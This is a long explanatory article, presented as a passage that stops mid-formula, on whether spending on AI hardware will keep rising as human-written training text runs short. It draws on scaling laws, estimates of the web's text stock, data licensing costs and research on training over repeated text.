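# Will spending on AI hardware keep rising if training data runs short?

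## Why would a shortage of data limit spending on hardware, and why might it not?

Large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals, learn to predict text. Since about 2020 developers have improved them mainly by building bigger models and training them on more text, both of which take more calculation, or compute. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them about 3.5-fold a year. People wrote most of the training text, and the supply is finite. Spending on hardware (chips, servers, data centres and their power) might therefore level off once developers have used the text up, because extra chips would have nothing new to process. The usual reply is that developers have plenty of other work for the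 chips.

### How much compute a training run takes

Language models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a forecast revised in 2024, puts one token at about 0.8 of an English word. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the right tokens more likely. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the model's grammar and broad knowledge of the world to this stage. A later and smaller stage, fine-tuning, adapts the model to particular tasks.

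Researchers count compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. The standard estimate comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, another 4. With N for parameters and D for training tokens, the compute C of a run is therefore

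C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The estimate leaves out some operations that take more computation when the model processes a longer passage at once. Kaplan and colleagues found that these operations added little computation in the models they studied.

A developer with a given compute budget can thus train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers did much the same. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and MT-NLG had 530 billion, yet both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

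Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned the advice. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' use of the same training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also points to the earlier study's parameter count, which left some parameters out. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by spending the compute budget of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, on a model a quarter of the size with 1.4 trillion tokens. This model, Chinchilla, scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's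 60.0%. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb.

The formula behind the rule also shows where a shortage of text would hurt. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the loss L, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too few tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants. With those constants, Gopher's penalty is about 0.05 for parameters and 0.13 for tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute, and its penalties are about 0.08 each. Gopher's total is higher because it had too little text for its size.

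### From a stock of text to a ceiling on compute

If a model should have 20 tokens for every parameter, then N = D/20. Substituting this in the compute rule gives

C ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D².

For Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 5.76 × 10²³ that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for Gopher's budget. They also projected 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a model with 10 trillion parameters, and the formula's result is within 10% of that compute figure. Villalobos and colleagues projected about 400 trillion tokens of usable public text around 2028 and matched it with roughly 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, while the formula gives 4.8 × 10²⁸.

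A fixed stock of text therefore implies a ceiling on efficient pretraining. That ceiling rises with the square of the amount of text, so doubling the text supports four times the compute. Compute that grows fivefold a year needs about 2.2 times as much text each year, close to the 2.4-fold annual growth in dataset sizes that Villalobos and colleagues measured for 2010 to 2024. Under the older advice of Kaplan and colleagues, the worry about running out of text would hardly have come up, because doubling the text would have supported about thirteen times the compute.

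A shortage of data limits only efficient pretraining. A developer can still train a larger model on the same text or train on the text more than once. The error caused by having too few tokens then falls more slowly or stops falling, so each further unit of compute improves the model less. Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that returns diminish when either model size or data stays fixed while the other grows.

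One of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used implied about 70 tokens per parameter rather than 20, which would cut the ceiling by a factor of 3.5. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph, fitted the formula again and got about 20, in line with the other two methods. The higher figure came from a fitting program that had stopped too early, as one of the original authors confirmed. The ratio also seems fairly stable as budgets grow, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes to the exponents α and β being nearly equal. It does depend on the quality of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which the best ratio was lower for better data, so a given amount of good text would support more compute than the same amount of poor text.

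A bigger reservation is that the ceiling extrapolates the rule to a budget of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly 90,000 times Chinchilla's. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, saw signs of curvature at high budgets, and never trained on the same text twice. The ceiling is probably better treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Developers also depart from the rule on purpose. A smaller model costs less to run for each user, so a company expecting many users may train it on far more text than would be most efficient for training alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with about 1,900 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 400 trillion tokens would support only about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the ceiling above. Text then runs short at a lower level of training compute. By that point, though, the company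 presumably also spends heavily on serving (running the finished model for its users), which the ceiling does not limit.

### Three different bills

The ceiling applies to a single pretraining run, and the cost of one run is a small part of what people usually call AI spending. In Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the runs that produced OpenAI's released models accounted for 9.6% of the company's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $480 million out of $5 billion. R&D compute covers experiments, training runs and a developer's own internal use, but not serving. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers whose R&D spending Epoch AI took from their stock-market listing documents. The sample is only three companies, and the OpenAI figure predates most of the recent growth. Still, a developer could stop enlarging its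 final runs and leave most of its compute spending unchanged, at least at first. Some of the remaining spending pays for experiments meant to improve the next big run, and a developer that expected little from that run would have less reason to fund them.

A developer's total compute bill includes both R&D and serving models to users. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

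The whole industry's capital expenditure is its spending on data centres and the chips inside them. Most headlines about AI spending refer to this figure. It includes purchases by cloud companies and others for purposes that have little to do with frontier training; Epoch AI observed in May 2026 that the leading developers did not use much of the world's AI compute. A cloud company pays for a chip when it buys it, while a developer that rents the chip pays over the following years, so capital expenditure runs ahead of use and depends on a forecast of demand.

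Evidence about one of these bills is often weak evidence about another. Spending on the largest pretraining run could level off while its developer's total spending rises, and a developer could be in trouble while capital expenditure rises elsewhere.

### When spending rises

Spending on chips equals the compute bought divided by the compute that a dollar buys, known as price-performance. In terms of annual growth factors,

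growth in spending = growth in compute bought ÷ growth in price-performance.

By definition, real spending on chips rises only if purchases of compute grow faster than price-performance improves, whatever the compute is for. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. At that rate, purchases have to grow by more than about 49% a year for spending to rise. If they grow by 30%, spending falls, even though the world has more computing power than before.

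Current growth is well above the threshold. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Dividing that by 1.49 implies that chip spending grows about 1.7-fold a year. Dividing the fivefold growth in training compute by 1.49 gives 3.4, close to the dashboard's figure of 3.5 for training costs, though the periods differ.

The threshold changes over time. Price-performance improved by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's measure also uses peak speeds from specification sheets and excludes servers, buildings and power. If their cost per unit of compute falls more slowly than that of chips, which seems plausible, the threshold for the full hardware bill is somewhat below 1.49.

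Taken strictly, the data argument implies that spending on hardware would fall, not just level off. Villalobos and colleagues allow for growth of between 0% and 10% a year in the text on the indexed web. Even at 10%, the ceiling on efficient compute rises by only 21% a year, because it scales with the square of the amount of text (1.1² = 1.21). Since compute also gets cheaper each year, a developer that did only one efficient run a year on all the available text would see the chip cost of that run fall by about a fifth each year, or by a third if the stock of text did not grow. Spending would hold steady or rise only if some other use of compute expanded.

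Capital expenditure is even more sensitive, because chips last for several years and purchases depend on how fast the installed stock grows. Suppose a company's computing capacity triples in one year, from 1 unit to 3, and doubles in the next, to 6. Leaving replacements aside, it buys 2 units in the first year and 3 in the second, which is 1.5 times as many. With price-performance up by a factor of 1.49, it spends almost exactly the same in both years, even though its capacity doubles in the second.

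### The argument for continued spending

The case that spending will keep rising despite a shortage of text has four premises.

1. Compute has uses other than pretraining on new human text: generating training data, for example, or letting a model practise on problems, or letting it reason for longer before it answers.
2. These uses improve models or earn revenue.
3. The improvement or the revenue is worth what the compute costs.
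4. Buyers can get the money, and suppliers can deliver the chips, power and buildings.

Popular arguments that a data shortage won't limit hardware spending often stop at the premise that developers could still use more chips. That premise is almost trivially true, because a developer could use any amount of compute by training on the same text over and over. But doing so would achieve almost nothing, and no investor would pay for it for long, so the premise isn't enough to show that spending will keep rising.

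To meet the threshold, uses of compute other than pretraining must also be large already or grow very fast from a small base. If a tenth of a developer's compute goes to pretraining and that amount stops growing, the rest has to grow by about 54% in the following year to keep real spending level. If half goes to pretraining, the rest has to grow by 98%.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) support the first two premises in the second *International AI Safety Report*. They report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including using more compute when a model answers, and that more compute in initial training also continues to help. They are more guarded about the third premise, writing that developers are betting that computing power will remain important and have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. These announcements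 show what the buyers expect, but buyers can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues also consider it plausible that data or energy bottlenecks will slow progress between now and 2030, and an energy bottleneck would make the fourth premise false.

Researchers began to question whether a data shortage would hold back AI soon after they first predicted one. In 2022, shortly after the Chinchilla result, Epoch (now Epoch AI) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text by about 2024. The projection assumed no major innovation in data efficiency, which Epoch called unrealistic in the same post. In April 2023, a reader asked about the projection in a comment on *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures in Machine Learning*. Sevilla (2023) replied that the "soft consensus" at Epoch was that data would probably not be a big obstacle compared with compute, because model-generated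 text and better data efficiency would make up for the shortage. He added that this was "more based on intuition than rigorous research". Villalobos and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at 10% that same year.

In 2024, Epoch AI argued when presenting the revised forecast that as data became scarce relative to compute, developers would put far more resources into synthetic data (text that models write), other kinds of data such as images and video, and learning more from each token. It expected these efforts to succeed because of the added investment.

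These claims are all about whether AI will keep *improving*. They bear on hardware spending only through the later premises, and a footnote to the 2024 piece gives a reason to doubt that this spending would keep rising. Epoch AI noted there that leading laboratories had so far spent far more on compute than on data, and that it would expect this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Developers might then pay publishers for archives and specialists for new material, in which case progress might continue while spending on chips stagnated. If developers instead get new data by running models to produce it, much of the data budget will be spent on compute.

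## How much human data is left, and can more be bought?

The ceiling of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP depends on Villalobos and colleagues' estimate that developers will have 400 trillion tokens of text available in 2028. Nobody can count the text on the web directly, so they reached this figure in steps, some of which are much less certain than others.

### Counting the text

Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the number of web pages in Google's index. They picked 100 words of varying rarity, measured how often each one appears in a large sample of web text, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

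The other two inputs are more certain. The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text (6,100 to 8,200), and a token takes up about 4 bytes (2 to 5). Multiplying 250 billion pages by 7,000 bytes and dividing by 4 bytes per token gives about 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues simulated the whole range of possible values and got a median of 510 trillion.

They also calculated a total from how much people write. Using figures from the big platforms, they estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, then scaled this by the number of internet users in each earlier year and added up the years. The result covers the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach. The smallest of their text estimates is for Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most open training sets draw on.

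| Stock of text | Median, trillion tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at over 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added each month. Much of that is probably not new text, because the archive revisits old addresses. Villalobos and colleagues counted only 75 billion distinct addresses when the total was 250 billion pages.

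These are raw totals, and much of the web is useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from other teams' filtering experiments that, after removing duplicates, developers could use 10% to 40% of web text without making the model much worse. In one experiment, the best results came from keeping only a tenth of the original text. Villalobos and colleagues then multiplied the remainder by roughly three to five, because a model can benefit from training on the same text several times.

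The two adjustments nearly cancel out. A fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion, and four passes over that make 400 trillion. So the "400 trillion tokens" behind the ceiling are about 100 trillion different tokens, each read about four times. Adding a further allowance for repetition to the ceiling counts repetition twice. With a single pass, the formula from the previous section gives 0.3 × (10¹⁴)², or 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

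In their summary of the paper, Villalobos and colleagues put the adjusted stock at a rounder 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The compute ceiling rises with the square of the amount of text, so that tenfold range becomes a hundredfold range in compute, from 3 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

### When training sets catch up with the stock

The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. At the historical growth of 2.4-fold a year, they would reach the estimated stock of 400 trillion in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues averaged this projection with another based on how much compute developers are likely to have, and their median date is also 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Errors in the stock estimate have a limited effect on the date, because at 2.4-fold growth, twice as much text would last less than ten months longer.

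Epoch AI seems not to have published a new estimate of the stock since then. *A Stargate for Data* (Depue, 2026), an essay calling for a huge data-collection effort, still uses 300 trillion tokens. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (Yao, 2026), an October article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, still gives 2026 to 2032. Both repeat the 2024 work, so they add no independent support.

Epoch AI's newer estimate is that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, which would bring the date forward to around the end of 2026. The individual models in the same database fit the older rate better, at least for 2024 and 2025. Meta's Llama 3-70B used 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B used 36 trillion a year later, which is 2.4 times as many. The database gives a far higher figure of 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that is more than six times the figure for a smaller model in the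 same family released on the same day, so it probably deserves little weight. The entries stop in August 2025 and include few figures for the leading closed models.

Training compute offers a second check on the date. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundredth of the ceiling. At fivefold growth a year, a run at the ceiling would come 2.9 years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, or in about mid-2028. Some of Grok 4's compute probably went to practice on problems after pretraining, which would make the date later. But developers may well have done larger, undisclosed runs since.

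The 2024 forecast was a large revision of the group's 2022 projection, which assumed a stock of only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to train a model better than curated collections of books and papers can, which raised the estimate fivefold. Models can also learn from repeated passes over the same text, which raised it by a further factor of two to five. The estimate grew because researchers had learned more about training, not because people had written much more, and later findings could move it in either direction.

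### What moves the date

Developers who train small models on extra text use up the stock sooner. At five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, Villalobos and colleagues expect the text to run out a year earlier, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. They also modelled how much extra text a profit-seeking developer would use. The result ranged from hardly any to enough for a hundred times the usual ratio, depending on how strongly customers respond to price and quality. At a hundred times, developers would have used all the text by 2025, but judging by disclosed training sets, they had not.

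Sparse models could bring the limit closer still. In a sparse model, or mixture of experts, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so a very large model needs fairly little compute per token. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) cites measurements of how much text such models need. The most efficient run used about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model when one parameter in eight was active, and about six times as many when one in 32 was. Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter was best for Llama 3 405B, an ordinary model, on its own data. Multiplying 40 by six gives 240 tokens per active parameter for the sparser model, compared with 20 under the Chinchilla rule.

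Using 240 tokens per parameter in the compute formula cuts the ceiling to a twelfth. The same 400 trillion tokens then support a run of only 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens. Nesov expected a data centre planned for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, to be big enough for a 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP run in 2026. On these numbers, the text could run short about now rather than in 2028.

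The figure of 240 comes from multiplying two results from different experiments and extrapolating to runs a hundred times larger than Meta's, and Nesov claims only that it might be right. Sparse models also learn more from each unit of compute, so one that runs out of text at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP may be as good as an ordinary model trained with much more compute. That makes a text shortage less harmful to AI progress, but it doesn't help hardware spending, which depends on how many FLOP developers can use.

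Images and video could add to the supply. In a 2024 study of what could limit training runs by 2030, Epoch AI estimated that there were roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online. If each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens of text, they add around 400 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in factors such as data quality and the number of passes over the data, Epoch AI estimated a total of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

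The top of that range depends on several favorable assumptions. In Epoch AI's illustration, the web holds 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 40 trillion images and seconds of video worth 100 tokens each, the total doubles by 2030, a fifth of it remains after filtering, and the model trains on that fifth ten times.

Estimates of how many text tokens an image or video is worth are also little better than guesswork. One existing model uses 1,024 tokens for an image, while efficient encoders use 32. Villalobos and colleagues point out that the useful part of a video may be mostly the speech, which comes to no more than 4 or 5 tokens a second. At 5 tokens a second, all 10 trillion seconds of video would add only 50 trillion tokens. There has also been little research on whether learning from images makes a model better at language, so although the stock exists, its value for a language model isn't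 established.

Private text is plentiful too. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social networks and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and they doubt that developers could, because doing so would violate users' privacy and the text is split among rival companies. Chatbot developers do have their own users' messages. According to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, people send ChatGPT around 2.5 billion prompts a day. Assuming an average of 40 tokens per prompt, that would be about 37 trillion tokens a year, roughly the size of Qwen3's whole training set. A lot of it would be repetitive or pasted from elsewhere.

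### Has the text already run out?

Some prominent people say human data has already run short. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data". In January 2025, Elon Musk said that AI training had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in 2024, TRT World reported.

Taken literally, this claim doesn't fit the estimates. If 10% to 40% of the indexed web is useful, it contains about 50 to 200 trillion different tokens, and Qwen3's 36 trillion are roughly 20% to 70% of that. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 article on the trade in training data, makes a weaker and more plausible claim that the easily accessible data is exhausted and the rest is harder to get or of lower quality. Musk did not treat the shortage as a reason to stop buying chips, and his company released Grok 4 six months later.

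Nathan Lambert argued in 2024, in Interconnects' *We aren't running out of training data*, that only *open* data is running short. Websites are blocking crawlers, which hurts academics and small companies, but Google or OpenAI can pay for licences, process video, or use data from their own products. He seems right about who suffers first. He also argues that technology companies would not be investing at record levels if they expected a lack of data to stop them. This argument can't help decide whether data will limit spending, because it takes the spending as proof that data won't.

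People also disagree about whether the unused text is worth having. One reader of Nesov's post suggested that large training sets are already repetitive in substance, since twenty explanations of the same equation teach little more physics than ten. Another replied that many things are individually rare, some appearing only once in a hundred billion tokens, so even unoriginal text helps by giving the model more examples of them. Nesov added that the usual scaling laws already account for the diminishing returns from unoriginal text. But if the remaining text is worse than what developers have already used, it will help less than those laws predict.

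Nobody outside the leading developers knows whether a shortage of text is limiting training today, and there is no public evidence that it is. Such evidence would have to show that a developer had enough compute for a larger pretraining run but held back because it lacked new text. Depue writes that AI is "now entering a data-limited regime", but gives no such example, and says a few paragraphs later that developers will hit the limits of public text "soon". The largest known run is far below the central estimate of the ceiling. If Nesov's ratio is right, the very largest runs of late 2026 may already be short of text, but their developers haven't said whether they are.

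The shortage is much clearer for particular subjects and languages. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to start a data business, argues in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* that existing datasets barely cover most economically important skills. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that only 1.3% of web content is in Chinese, and that Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028. If the same share held for tokens, the indexed web would have about 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering, a fifth as many as Qwen3 was trained on.

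### What money can buy

Developers can license text that already exists. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports that 79% of large news sites now block AI crawlers, that the publisher News Corp has announced licensing deals worth about $400 million, and that the discussion site Reddit earns about $60 million a year from its contracts. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI expects copyright to reduce the quality of the available text more than the amount, because books and major news outlets are the sources most likely to be withheld.

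Licences look cheap compared with chips. Villalobos and colleagues put Reddit's archive at roughly 600 billion tokens, so $60 million comes to about $100 per million tokens in the first year. At that price, another 100 trillion tokens, enough to double the stock of useful text, would cost $10 billion. But sellers would be hard to find, because it would take more than 160 archives the size of Reddit's, and the only bigger collections are people's private posts and messages. Lambert suspects that developers sign these deals mainly to avoid lawsuits.

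The alternative is to pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, every day for a year, would produce 70 trillion words, or nearly 90 trillion tokens, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Commissioning that much text for general pretraining would cost more than a computing system able to do a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which Nesov puts at about $140 billion.

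The data that developers commission is much smaller and more specialised. Yao describes how Snorkel AI, a data company whose revenue has reportedly grown 18-fold in a year, has experts set the rules for a dataset and uses software to apply them at scale. For a system that screens cancer patients, specialists at a New York hospital wrote eight rules for classifying medical records and checked the results against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. Other vendors sell tasks and simulated workplaces for training models. All of this fills gaps in what a model can do, but it doesn't add noticeably to the trillions of tokens needed for pretraining.

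### Could data take money away from hardware?

Figures for total spending on human data are rough. *Feeding the machine* cites investors and industry insiders who put it at over $10 billion in 2025, nearly all from about five companies. Depue puts it at about $7 billion a year as of mid-2026, counting only payments to outside vendors. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. By Depue's figure, all outside data vendors together receive about 14% of that amount.

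Exame mentions industry reports that data makes up as much as 30% of the cost of training some advanced models. Even if that is true, it may not amount to much, because final training runs are a small part of total spending. If compute for a set of runs cost $480 million, as OpenAI's did in 2024, and data made up 30% of the combined cost, the data would cost about $200 million.

Depue expects spending on data to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, and argues that it should approach spending on compute because data and compute matter equally. Andrew Ho also predicts more than $100 billion in the years ahead, though he is building a data business and so has a stake in the forecast. Depue's forecast requires data vendors' income to roughly double every year, which isn't absurd given how fast some of them are growing. But two inputs can be equally necessary without costing the same, as with a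 car and its fuel. And the bulk text that pretraining lacks is mostly not for sale at a price developers could justify, so they can't spend much to relieve that shortage.

Buying data tends to increase the demand for compute. Extra text makes larger training runs worthwhile, and a model that practises on a purchased task uses compute with every attempt. Data spending would reduce hardware spending only if a developer's total budget were fixed, and even then the effect would currently be small. Another $7 billion would be enough to double the combined income of all outside vendors. If OpenAI had taken that much out of its 2026 compute budget, it would still have had $43 billion for compute, about two and a half times as much as the year before.

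## How much more computing can pretraining use on a fixed body of text?

The ceiling of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP already includes four passes over about 100 trillion different tokens. Once new text runs out, how much more hardware pretraining can use depends on how long further passes and larger models keep lowering the loss.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) published the best-known early measurements of training on repeated text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes over the same text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that had read 178 billion different tokens once.

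They assumed that each pass teaches the model a fixed fraction of what it has left to learn from the text, so every pass is worth a little less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives, approximately,

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. D′, the effective data, is the amount of entirely new text that would have helped as much. It replaces D in the Chinchilla loss formula. R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. Fitting the formula to 182 runs gave R* = 15.4.

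With four passes, R is 3 and e^(−3/15.4) is 0.823. The repeats are therefore worth 15.4 × 0.177 = 2.7 times the original text, for a total of 3.7. The same sum for more passes shows where the returns fade:

| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of U | Value of one more token at that point, compared with a new one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 38% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 8% |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0% |

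Going from 16 passes to 40 costs 2.5 times the compute and adds only 43% to the effective data.

Under this formula, more passes over the text can never make a model worse. They sometimes did in the experiments, but Muennighoff and colleagues left most of those runs out of the fit because a developer can stop training when the loss levels off.

Small datasets could use a great deal of compute before that happened. With 100 million tokens, loss was lowest when the model had 20 to 60 times as many parameters as in an efficient single-pass run and trained for 20 to 60 passes. That loss was less than half the single-pass run's. Muennighoff and colleagues put the increase in compute at about 7,000 times, although 60 times the parameters and 60 passes would multiply compute by only 3,600.

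### Getting more out of the same text

Repeating the same text eventually stops helping because the model overfits. It memorises particular sentences instead of learning patterns that hold for other text, and its loss on new text starts to rise. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to delay this and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens of web text and models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With ordinary settings, the best loss was 3.75. After a certain number of passes through the text, the models got worse, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million.

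Stronger regularisation, which means anything that makes memorising harder, removed much of the problem. The usual method is weight decay: at every step, the training program shrinks all the parameters slightly towards zero, so that a parameter stays large only if the data keeps pushing it up. The best setting for the larger models was about thirty times the standard one. With it, the loss kept falling as models grew, close to the curve

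L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. The largest model had 140 times as many parameters for its data as the Chinchilla ratio recommends. By this curve its loss was about 3.47, so an infinitely large model would have gained only another 0.04.

Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further with an ensemble. They trained several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and document order, and averaged their predictions. One proposed explanation is that each model picks up different features of the text. As the number of 300-million-parameter models grew, the loss approached 3.27. When the models were also made larger, it approached 3.17.

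A developer using the ordinary recipe would need about 5.2 times as much text to match the loss of 3.17. This estimate comes from fitting curves to the end points of other curves, and Kim and colleagues warn that such fits are noisy. The models they trained showed smaller gains. Their best single model matched what the ordinary recipe would achieve with 2.1 times as much text, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched what it would achieve with 3.75 times as much.

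Running five or eight models for every answer would take a lot of compute, but distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, avoids most of it. An ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, with a loss of 3.32, generated text. A new 300-million-parameter model trained on a mixture of that text and the original reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size without distillation. The compute for training the ensemble is then needed only once.

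Pretraining can also use more compute by training on a masked copy of the text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models predict the next token twice, once from the normal text and once from a copy with randomly masked words, which roughly doubles the compute per step. Adding this to strong weight decay lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, and they estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text.

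*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argued that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in masked words, get more from repeated text than ordinary models do. Xu and colleagues reproduced this gap at the usual weight decay, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model did slightly better, at 3.42 against 3.48. Most of the apparent advantage seems to have come from weak regularisation of the ordinary models.

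### When more compute makes the model worse

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put overfitting into the loss formula directly. Their simplest version is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/(U × (1 + R))ᵝ + P × R × N/U.

This formula counts a repeated token in full as training, but its last term adds a penalty for repetition. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the text, and the constant P sets its level. A longer version uses four constants for the penalty instead of one and allows each extra pass to do more damage than the last. In the paper's own runs, the simple version explained 95% of the variation in loss among models trained for several passes and the longer one explained 99%, compared with 58% for Muennighoff and colleagues' formula.

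A harder test is to use a formula to choose a good run before anyone has trained it. Lovelace and colleagues fixed the text at 500 million tokens, used each formula to calculate the best split between model size and passes over the text, and trained a model with each split. The table gives perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss (lower is better).

| Formula | Run at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Perplexity | Run at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Perplexity |
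|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 390M parameters, 8 passes | 18.95 | 700M, 10 passes | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 550M, 6 passes | 18.65 | 950M, 7 passes | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700M, 5 passes | 18.48 | 2.2B, 3 passes | 17.73 |

Under the two older formulas, doubling the compute produced a worse model. Under the newer one, the extra compute went into a much larger model trained with fewer passes over the text, and the loss fell. So beyond some compute budget, which depends on the amount of text, repeating the text more makes the model worse, and extra compute is better used to train a larger model.

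Muennighoff and colleagues had instead recommended smaller models and more passes, because in their fit extra parameters lost value faster than extra passes did. Lovelace and colleagues traced that recommendation to the constants for single-pass training, which the earlier study had taken from someone else's runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in the earlier study's own single-pass results. With constants fitted to that study's data, the recommendation changed to larger models and fewer passes.

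Stronger regularisation, such as higher weight decay, lets a model gain more from extra compute on the same text. With 500 million tokens and the standard weight decay, tripling the compute from 10¹⁹ FLOP lowered perplexity by 2%, from 18.52 to 18.16. With weight decay ten times as strong, the same increase lowered it by 11%, from 18.75 to 16.63. Strong weight decay makes a model slightly worse when text is plentiful, so a developer has reason to use it only when text is scarce.

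Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, reach a stricter conclusion. In their formula, a model that trains for long enough on D different examples has a loss that depends on

a/Nᵅ + c × Nᵞ/Dᵟ.

The first term is familiar from the Chinchilla formula, and the second is the penalty for having so many parameters that the model overfits. One falls and the other rises as N grows, so the sum has a minimum, at

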